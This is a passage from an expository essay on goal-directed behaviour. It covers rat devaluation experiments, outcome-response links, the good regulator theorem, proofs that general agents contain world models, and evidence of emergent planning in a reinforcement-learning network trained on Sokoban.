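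Russek and colleagues also have a biological reason for taking stored predictions seriously. Rats stop adjusting to devaluation after damage to the dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine. They keep adjusting after damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum, even when they have had enough training to form a habit. The two regions belong to similar circuits, though one might expect them to be built quite differently if one planned and the other stored values. Russek and colleagues suggest that both learn values by the same rule, which the dorsomedial region applies to predicted states and the dorsolateral region applies to the current state.

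If they are right, Spurrett has some support for his view that an animal evaluates future outcomes with the same machinery it uses for immediate incentives. But the suggestion is about how the brain learns values. It does not explain why the rats in Balleine's experiments needed to taste a food again before its new value affected some of their actions, but not before it affected others.

### Links between responses and outcomes

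Psychologists who study learning often describe knowledge of outcomes as links between mental representations. A link from response to outcome makes a rat think of sucrose when it thinks of pressing a lever, and a link from outcome to response does the reverse.

Neither link can fully explain goal-directed action. With a link from response to outcome, the rat can predict what pressing would do, but only after something else has made it consider pressing. A link from outcome to response can prompt an action, but it prompts the same one whether or not the rat wants the outcome. Watson, Wiers and colleagues (2018), in *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming*, ask why people with such links would not get stuck in endless loops, with each outcome prompting an action that produced another outcome.

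In 2009 Sanne de Wit and Anthony Dickinson combined the two links in a version of the *associative-cybernetic model*. If the sight of the chamber makes a hungry rat think of sucrose, the link from outcome to response makes it think of pressing, but not strongly enough to make it press. The link from response to outcome then lets the rat evaluate what pressing would bring. If sucrose is attractive at the time, a general motivational system strengthens whatever response the rat is considering, and the rat presses. If sucrose has become disgusting, the system does not strengthen the response.

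A rat that worked like this would pass a devaluation test and meet Dickinson's two criteria. But it would consider one response at a time and look only one step ahead. To reach food through several doors, it would also need a way to join the steps.

Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, rely more heavily on the link from outcome to response. They define a goal as the representation of an outcome that the animal has chosen because of its current motivational value. They hypothesize that the nucleus accumbens combines several sources of value and helps the prefrontal cortex select an outcome, which then activates an action that has produced it before.

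A rat that had eaten its fill of sucrose would select pellets, and thinking of pellets would make it pull the chain. This rat would also pass a devaluation test, even if it never predicted what pulling the chain would do. It would have a represented goal and a learned way to reach it, but it would not have worked out that pulling the chain was a good way to get pellets.

### When a cue brings an unwanted outcome to mind

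There is good evidence that people have links from outcome to response. In 2001 Birgit Elsner and Bernhard Hommel had volunteers press two keys, one of which always produced a high tone and the other a low tone. Later, the volunteers had to press a key when they heard a tone. They were slower when the required key was not the one that had produced that tone, as though hearing the tone had already started the other response.

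A cue can have a similar effect by making someone think of an outcome. In 2008 Signe Bray and colleagues taught people that a square came before chocolate milk and a circle before orange juice. Separately, the people learned that a left key brought the milk and a right key the juice. When they could press either key, they chose the left more often after seeing the square and the right more often after the circle. The shapes had never appeared with the keys, so they must have influenced the choice through the drink each shape shared with a key. Psychologists call this *outcome-specific transfer*.

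The effect of such links usually persists after the person stops wanting the outcome, whereas it should disappear if the links produced goal-directed action by themselves. In an earlier experiment by Watson and colleagues, people learned to press one key for chocolate Smarties and another for popcorn, and learned which patterns came before each food. They then ate as much as they wanted of one food. With no pattern on the screen, they pressed less for that food, as goal-directed people should. But when its pattern appeared, they pressed more for it, and this increase was about as large as the one for the food they still wanted.

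Most of the other experiments that Watson and colleagues review gave similar results. Rats that have become averse to a food still respond to its cues by performing the action that used to produce it. Health warnings and nicotine replacement do not reduce the effect of cigarette pictures on smokers' choices. In one study, people who had learned to press keys to prevent unpleasant sounds in their headphones kept responding to the warning cues after the experimenters removed the headphones.

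Four human studies did find a smaller effect after devaluation. Watson and colleagues think three of them encouraged people to reason explicitly, for instance by setting the task in a stock market. In the fourth, by Andreas Eder and David Dignath, people tasted a spoiled drink just before the test and again halfway through, so they may have learned from the taste. Eder and Dignath found no reduction when they ran the test without the drinks.

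The usual design might also hide a real influence of value. People already press often for a food they want, so its cue has little room to increase their pressing, while a cue for an unwanted food has plenty. Robert Rescorla avoided this problem in rats by pairing each cue and each response with two foods and then devaluing one food from each pair, so the rats had no reason to prefer either response before a cue appeared. They were still just as likely to perform a response when it shared a devalued food with the cue as when it shared a valued one.

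Outcome-specific transfer and the salt experiment may be compatible, because a cue can affect behaviour in more than one way. It can make an animal more active in general, and this effect weakens when the animal no longer wants the outcome. It can also attract the animal, and in the salt experiment a new need changed this effect immediately, so that the metal lever attracted the salt-deprived rats. But a cue's power to prompt one particular learned response, as in outcome-specific transfer, appears not to adjust.

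Thinking of something unpleasant can make a response with an unpleasant result easier to produce, even when people don't want that result. In 2002 Tom Beckers and colleagues taught people that one of two responses would give them an electric shock. People later used the same responses to answer a question about a word's grammar. They gave the response associated with the shock faster when the word was unpleasant, though they presumably did not want a shock.

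### What the tests show about outcomes, goals and means

Outcome-specific transfer is good evidence that an animal knows about outcomes. A square paired with chocolate milk can make a person favour the left key only if the person connects that key with chocolate milk. But a person who presses for popcorn after eating too much of it is not guided by the goal of having popcorn, so the thought of an outcome can influence an action without being a goal.

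An action is evidence of a represented goal only if it also depends on the outcome's current worth. Rats meet this condition when they give up only the action for a food they no longer want, or when they begin to work for sucrose after drinking it while thirsty. In both cases, the rat's behavior depends on a particular outcome that is not in front of it.

Stored predictions complicate this conclusion a little. The agent that starts in room 1 has a number that stands for a future visit to room 5. That number helps guide it there, so the agent seems to have a represented goal in a minimal sense. But it may add up the worth of a hundred possible rooms without selecting any as its target. Molinaro and Collins's volunteers kept heading for their chosen target when another was closer, which is better evidence of a goal in Mannella and colleagues' more demanding sense.

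To show inference about means, an agent has to combine separately learned facts that a stored prediction could not already have combined. For example, it could choose room 2 after learning from inside rooms 3 and 4 that the routes had changed, provided it had little time for replay. People can also judge whether they would enjoy something they have never come across, such as tea-flavoured jelly. Russek and colleagues think this requires the brain to compute at least some values at the moment of choice.

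Experimenters could make devaluation a better test of such inference by also changing the sequence of actions that leads to the outcome. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, which applies learning theory to behavioural teaching for autism, an agent with stored predictions should adjust at once when an outcome loses value if it has practised the sequence well, but not if the sequence has recently changed. A planner should adjust at once in both cases.

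Standard devaluation tests do not separate planning from stored predictions, which gives some support to Sterelny's reluctance to credit rats with reasoning. It does not support his alternative, since a rat with stored predictions still knows which action leads to which food. Momennejad and colleagues call reliance on stored predictions a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* likewise describes such behaviour as not fully goal-directed, because it adjusts poorly to new routes. Dickinson's definition of goal-directed action, however, covers the rat whether it works out what the lever brings each time or relies on a stored prediction.

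## What success at reaching goals shows about an agent's inner workings

Devaluation and detour experiments reveal something about an animal's mind because the experimenter changes one thing and sees whether the animal's behaviour changes with it. Someone who watches an animal in the wild usually sees only that it keeps finding water. Several theorists have tried to prove that any agent that succeeds at reaching its goals must have an internal model of the world, whatever the agent is made of.

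### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt is by the engineer Roger Conant and the cybernetician Ross Ashby. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in some system, where the event and the response together produce an outcome. They took regulation to be successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, and measured the variation by entropy:

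*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

Suppose an animal loses two litres of water on a hot day and one litre on a cool day. If it drinks two litres on hot days and one on cool days, it always ends the day with as much water as it started with, so the entropy of its water level at the end of the day is zero.

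The proof uses the fact that if a regulator responds to hot days in two ways that have different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy by favouring one of them. So the best regulator varies its response to an event only when the outcome is the same either way, and it can then drop all but one of the responses without loss. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this pairing of events with responses a model of the system, and they conclude that a brain that keeps its owner alive successfully and efficiently must model its environment.

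This is a weak notion of a model. "Drink two litres when it is hot and one when it is cool" is cue-bound control, and an animal could follow the rule without any information about what would happen if it drank less. The model can contain even less information than that, because the pairing may assign the same response to every event, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. They say the theorem actually shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises entropy must have a deterministic policy, so it always responds to the same event in the same way.

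The title also overstates the result in another way. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some of the best regulators are not models, and say only that these are unnecessarily complex. An animal that chose at random between two equally good ponds would be one of them, so only the simplest of the best regulators must have a deterministic policy. Their measure of success is also odd, because an animal that ended every day exactly one litre short of water would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score, even though the shortage would kill it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) credits the theorem with inspiring many researchers but describes its premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

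Researchers in artificial life, who build simple robots and simulated creatures, have made many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, account for these agents by changing what "model" means. An observer decides which pairs of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good pairs that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information.

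Suppose only one of two ponds has water, and an animal keeps returning to the pond where it last drank. When the animal heads for the first pond, an observer can say it believes the water is there. This is reasonable, but the animal might have only a cached value for each walk. An animal that can only go to the first pond is also a good regulator, because it succeeds as long as the water is there, though its "belief" can never change. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which does its job just by existing, and they contrast it with a detective whose beliefs change with each clue.

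Unlike Conant and Ashby's, this theorem covers every successful regulator. Because that includes objects as simple as a doorstop, success alone does not show that an agent has a model in any interesting sense. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model depends partly on the observer, but they add that the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real features of the agent.

### A world model recovered from choices

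Richens and colleagues define a world model much more strictly, as a set of close estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another (the transition function that a planner uses). They prove that an agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain one.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of each step never changes. It also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and makes the same choice whenever it has the same goal and history.

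The agent receives its goals as instructions. A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple ones, and a goal may also let the agent choose between sequences. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent is competent, for a given failure rate δ, if its chance of success on every goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, a competent agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

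An experimenter can recover the probabilities by giving the agent a series of bets. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it, but the experimenter does not know this. The experimenter tells the robot either to step left and then have the door open at most *r* times in ten pushes, or to step right and then have it open more than *r* times out of ten. The robot's first step shows which bet it has taken.

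| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* openings | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best possible robot switches from right to left when *r* reaches 3, so the experimenter estimates that the door opens 30% of the time. With a robot whose failure rate is 0.5, the estimate could be anything from 20% to 40%. When *r* is 2 or 3, the worse bet is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one, so this robot may take either, and it could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

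Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

where *P* is the true probability. For the door, this gives the following limits:

| Failure rate | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must contain accurate information if it does so on long enough goals. The limit on error is less useful for rare events. If the door opened only once in a thousand pushes, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101 could be wrong by nearly five times the true probability, so it might have no information about the door opening.

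Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents on random journeys through an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

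The result does not extend to short-sighted agents. Suppose a robot can go through either of two doors and has to succeed only at goals that its next step settles. It will choose the left door whether the left opens 90% of the time and the right 10%, or the left 51% and the right 49%. Its choice shows which door is more likely to open, but not how likely either is to open. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind place no useful limit on any single probability. A rat that presses a lever for an immediate pellet is close to this case, so its success is much weaker evidence of what it knows than a devaluation test would provide.

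The range of goals matters as much as their length. A temporal-difference learner can learn to reach one pond as well as possible using only stored values, so the theorem implies little about an animal that reliably meets one need in a familiar place. It would apply to an animal that could carry out almost any sequence of visits the first time it had reason to, but few animals have shown anything close to this ability.

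Richens and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. It is a good challenge if the aim is an agent that can take on new goals, but Brooks's robot had only a few fixed jobs. They also suggest that animals evolved world models because they had to solve new navigation problems without practice and could die if they failed. This would explain world models without appealing to complex social lives or unpredictable food. The theorem supports the claim that such animals would need a model, but it cannot show that any animal's ancestors faced those demands.

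### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes proves that the experimenter can still recover the probabilities, though less accurately, from an agent that sometimes chooses at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. Some such limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets on the door would do at least half as well as the best possible robot without knowing anything about the door.

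He also shows that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose the robot can bet either that the door will open on the next push or that it will stay shut for several pushes in a row. If the true probability of opening is 30% per push, the door has a 34% chance of staying shut for three pushes and a 24% chance of staying shut for four. The best possible robot would therefore bet on three failures over one opening, but on one opening over four failures. Those two choices alone imply that the door opens between about 28% and 32% of the time.

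The theorem also holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in. An agent to which every place looks the same must still contain the probabilities if it reliably makes the right bets. Cifuentes explains that these goals require almost no skill after the first step, because an agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the door and push it as often as necessary. The agent needs knowledge only to choose the bet. The result might fail if the agent also had to reach its goals quickly.

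Success at reaching goals need not show that an agent knows how its world works if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world. If every place looks the same, an agent can do perfectly well on goals about how things look without knowing how one place leads to another. An animal's success could reflect either kind of goal. A thirsty animal may need to know less about the world if its goal is to have the sensations of drinking than if its goal is to take in water. Natural selection favours animals that actually get water, but the sensations of drinking usually accompany taking in water, so an animal could often manage with the simpler goal.

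### Information recovered and information used

Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent plans with it. In the robot example, a designer who knew that the door opened 30% of the time could work out the right first step for each of the ten bets and give the robot the list. The experimenter could then recover the 30% from the robot's behaviour, even though only the designer had used it to choose the steps.

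The proof by Richens and colleagues needs only *n* well-chosen goals, and an agent could have a list of responses for those. It is reasonable to argue that a truly general agent could not rely on a list, because the number of possible goals grows too fast with depth. Cifuentes estimates that with two states, two actions and a depth of only three, there are roughly 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible goals, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent that handled them all would have to work out its responses somehow, and planning is an obvious way to do it.

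Stored predictions provide another example. An observer who could read *M*, the successor representation's table of expected visits, could work backwards to *T*, the probabilities of the single steps (with *I* and γ as before):

*T* = (*I* − *M*⁻¹) / γ

All the information is there, but the agent does not use it in this form, so it chooses the wrong room after a route changes. To find out whether an agent plans, researchers have to change what it knows and see what it does, or examine its inner workings.

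### Plans inside a trained network

Artificial neural networks are easier to examine than brains because researchers can record and alter the activity of every unit. The clearest evidence of planning in a network trained only by reward comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

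Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues had introduced. It had no built-in model of the puzzle or procedure for searching through moves. Bush and colleagues first looked for concepts that would be useful in planning, using *probes*, small classifiers that learn to detect a particular concept in a network's internal activity. They then examined how plans formed in that activity.

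A probe can mislead, because the network may not use the information that the probe detects. Richens and colleagues also mention the risk that the probe itself computes some of the information it seems to detect. Interventions address both problems. If a pattern of activity is a plan to push a box left, replacing it with the pattern for pushing right should change the network's behaviour. Bush and colleagues intervened on the plans they had found and confirmed that these plans affected what the network did.

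The plans also emerged along with an ability to benefit from extra computing time. Extra time could help a network that was still working out its plan, but not one with a fixed list of responses. Bush and colleagues found that the network's planning strongly resembled a search that runs forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal, with several parts happening at once.

An earlier finding was weaker. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello had learned to represent the state of the board. Richens and colleagues distinguish such a representation from what they call a world model, because a player can know where the pieces are without knowing what each move would lead to. A plan that guides the Sokoban network's later pushes is better evidence that the network predicts the effects of its actions.

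Richens and colleagues worry that arguments from interventions can be circular. They think expecting an agent to respond sensibly to a change in its model amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. This is a fair objection to anyone who takes the sensible response for granted, but much less of a problem for researchers who test whether the agent responds that way.

The Sokoban result matters for Spurrett's argument that values could have come before beliefs, because it shows that a network that learns only from reward can end up with plans. Bees and cockroaches learn from reward, but that does not show that they have only values. The result does not show that they plan either, since Bush and colleagues studied one kind of network on one puzzle. And because the aim of Sokoban never changes, the result does not show that the network could use its plans for a new goal, as a rat does when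 it stops working for a food it no longer wants.

### When learning from reward makes an agent

By convention, computer scientists call any system that learns from reward an "agent". In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), Butlin asks when reinforcement learning makes a system an agent in a fuller sense.

A low standard would require only that a system's behaviour depends on the results of its earlier behaviour. This would include an animal that has only cached values but exclude a doorstop. It would also fit Spurrett's view that learning from reward is a sure sign of preferences. A higher standard, as in Dickinson's two criteria, would require the system to act because of what it expects its action to bring about and what that outcome is worth.

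The low standard has trouble with networks that stop learning. Engineers usually fix a network's connection strengths after training, so reward no longer affects them. If agency requires continued learning, the Sokoban network stops being an agent when training ends, even though it still solves the same puzzles in the same way. A defender could say that a history of learning is enough, much as a heart has the function of pumping because of how hearts evolved. But then two networks with identical connections could differ in agency because an engineer had trained one and copied the other. The higher standard avoids this problem because it depends on what the network does now, but it excludes many systems that most people in the field would call agents, including any that rely entirely on cached values.

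### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

Each of these standards assumes that there is a fact about which goals a system has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure this objectively. It mainly criticises a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this measure, a system is goal-directed towards an end to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is pursuing that end. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese in a maze scores high for the goal of getting cheese, and a mouse that wanders at random scores low.

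Some of the objections concern odd cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one that is wandering, and the maze is a poor test of whether a mouse wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that technical changes could deal with such problems. Tom Everitt and colleagues have also suggested a way to separate a lack of motivation from a lack of ability, by first estimating what an agent can do and then checking how much of that ability it uses.

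The more serious objection is that the same behavior can fit several descriptions of the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well the researcher's model fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

Experimenters already have ways to separate some of these goals, however. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention roughly as follows: an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with another action that was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going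 to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

The definition can also handle an action with several purposes. For a hungry and thirsty animal, the water in a fruit might be worth 32 and the energy 15, while the effort of climbing to reach it subtracts 5, so climbing is worth 42. If resting were guaranteed to supply the same water, it would be worth 32, and if it supplied only the energy, it would be worth 15. The animal would still climb in either case. If resting supplied both, it would be worth 47, and the animal would rest. It therefore climbs for the water and the energy together. Contingency degradation is a practical version of this test, in which rats work less for a particular food when they also receive that food without working.

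Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that no set of experiments will rule out every alternative. A mouse might want cheese only until next Thursday, for example, so the researcher still has to decide which possibilities are worth testing. This is true of most measurement, though, and choosing the question doesn't determine the answer. A researcher can choose to test whether the mouse wants cheese or anything yellow, but the result depends on what the mouse does when the two are in different places.

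Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural test matches the agent's own intentions only if the agent keeps choosing well as circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only when it benefits. An overtrained rat that keeps pressing for a food it no longer wants does not meet these conditions. The test also identifies only what the agent is trying to achieve, not how it chooses its actions. A planner and a learner with stored predictions could both stop taking an action once they could get its outcome without it.

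Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw connection strengths which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But networks can do the same task with very different connections, so this result does not show that a goal is undetectable within any single network. Bush and colleagues studied activity instead of connections and checked their findings by intervening. But they had to decide in advance which concepts to look for, so they might have missed a plan that took an unexpected form.

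Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues reported in 2024 that some neurons in mice track how far the animal has progressed towards a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. They may be right, since a mouse could learn which stage of a familiar task it has reached without representing where the task ends. But in O'Reilly and colleagues' theory, a goal includes a way of perceiving progress, so these neurons could be part of a represented goal. One test would be to change the outcome's value halfway through the task, let the mouse learn the new value elsewhere, and see whether it still finishes the task.
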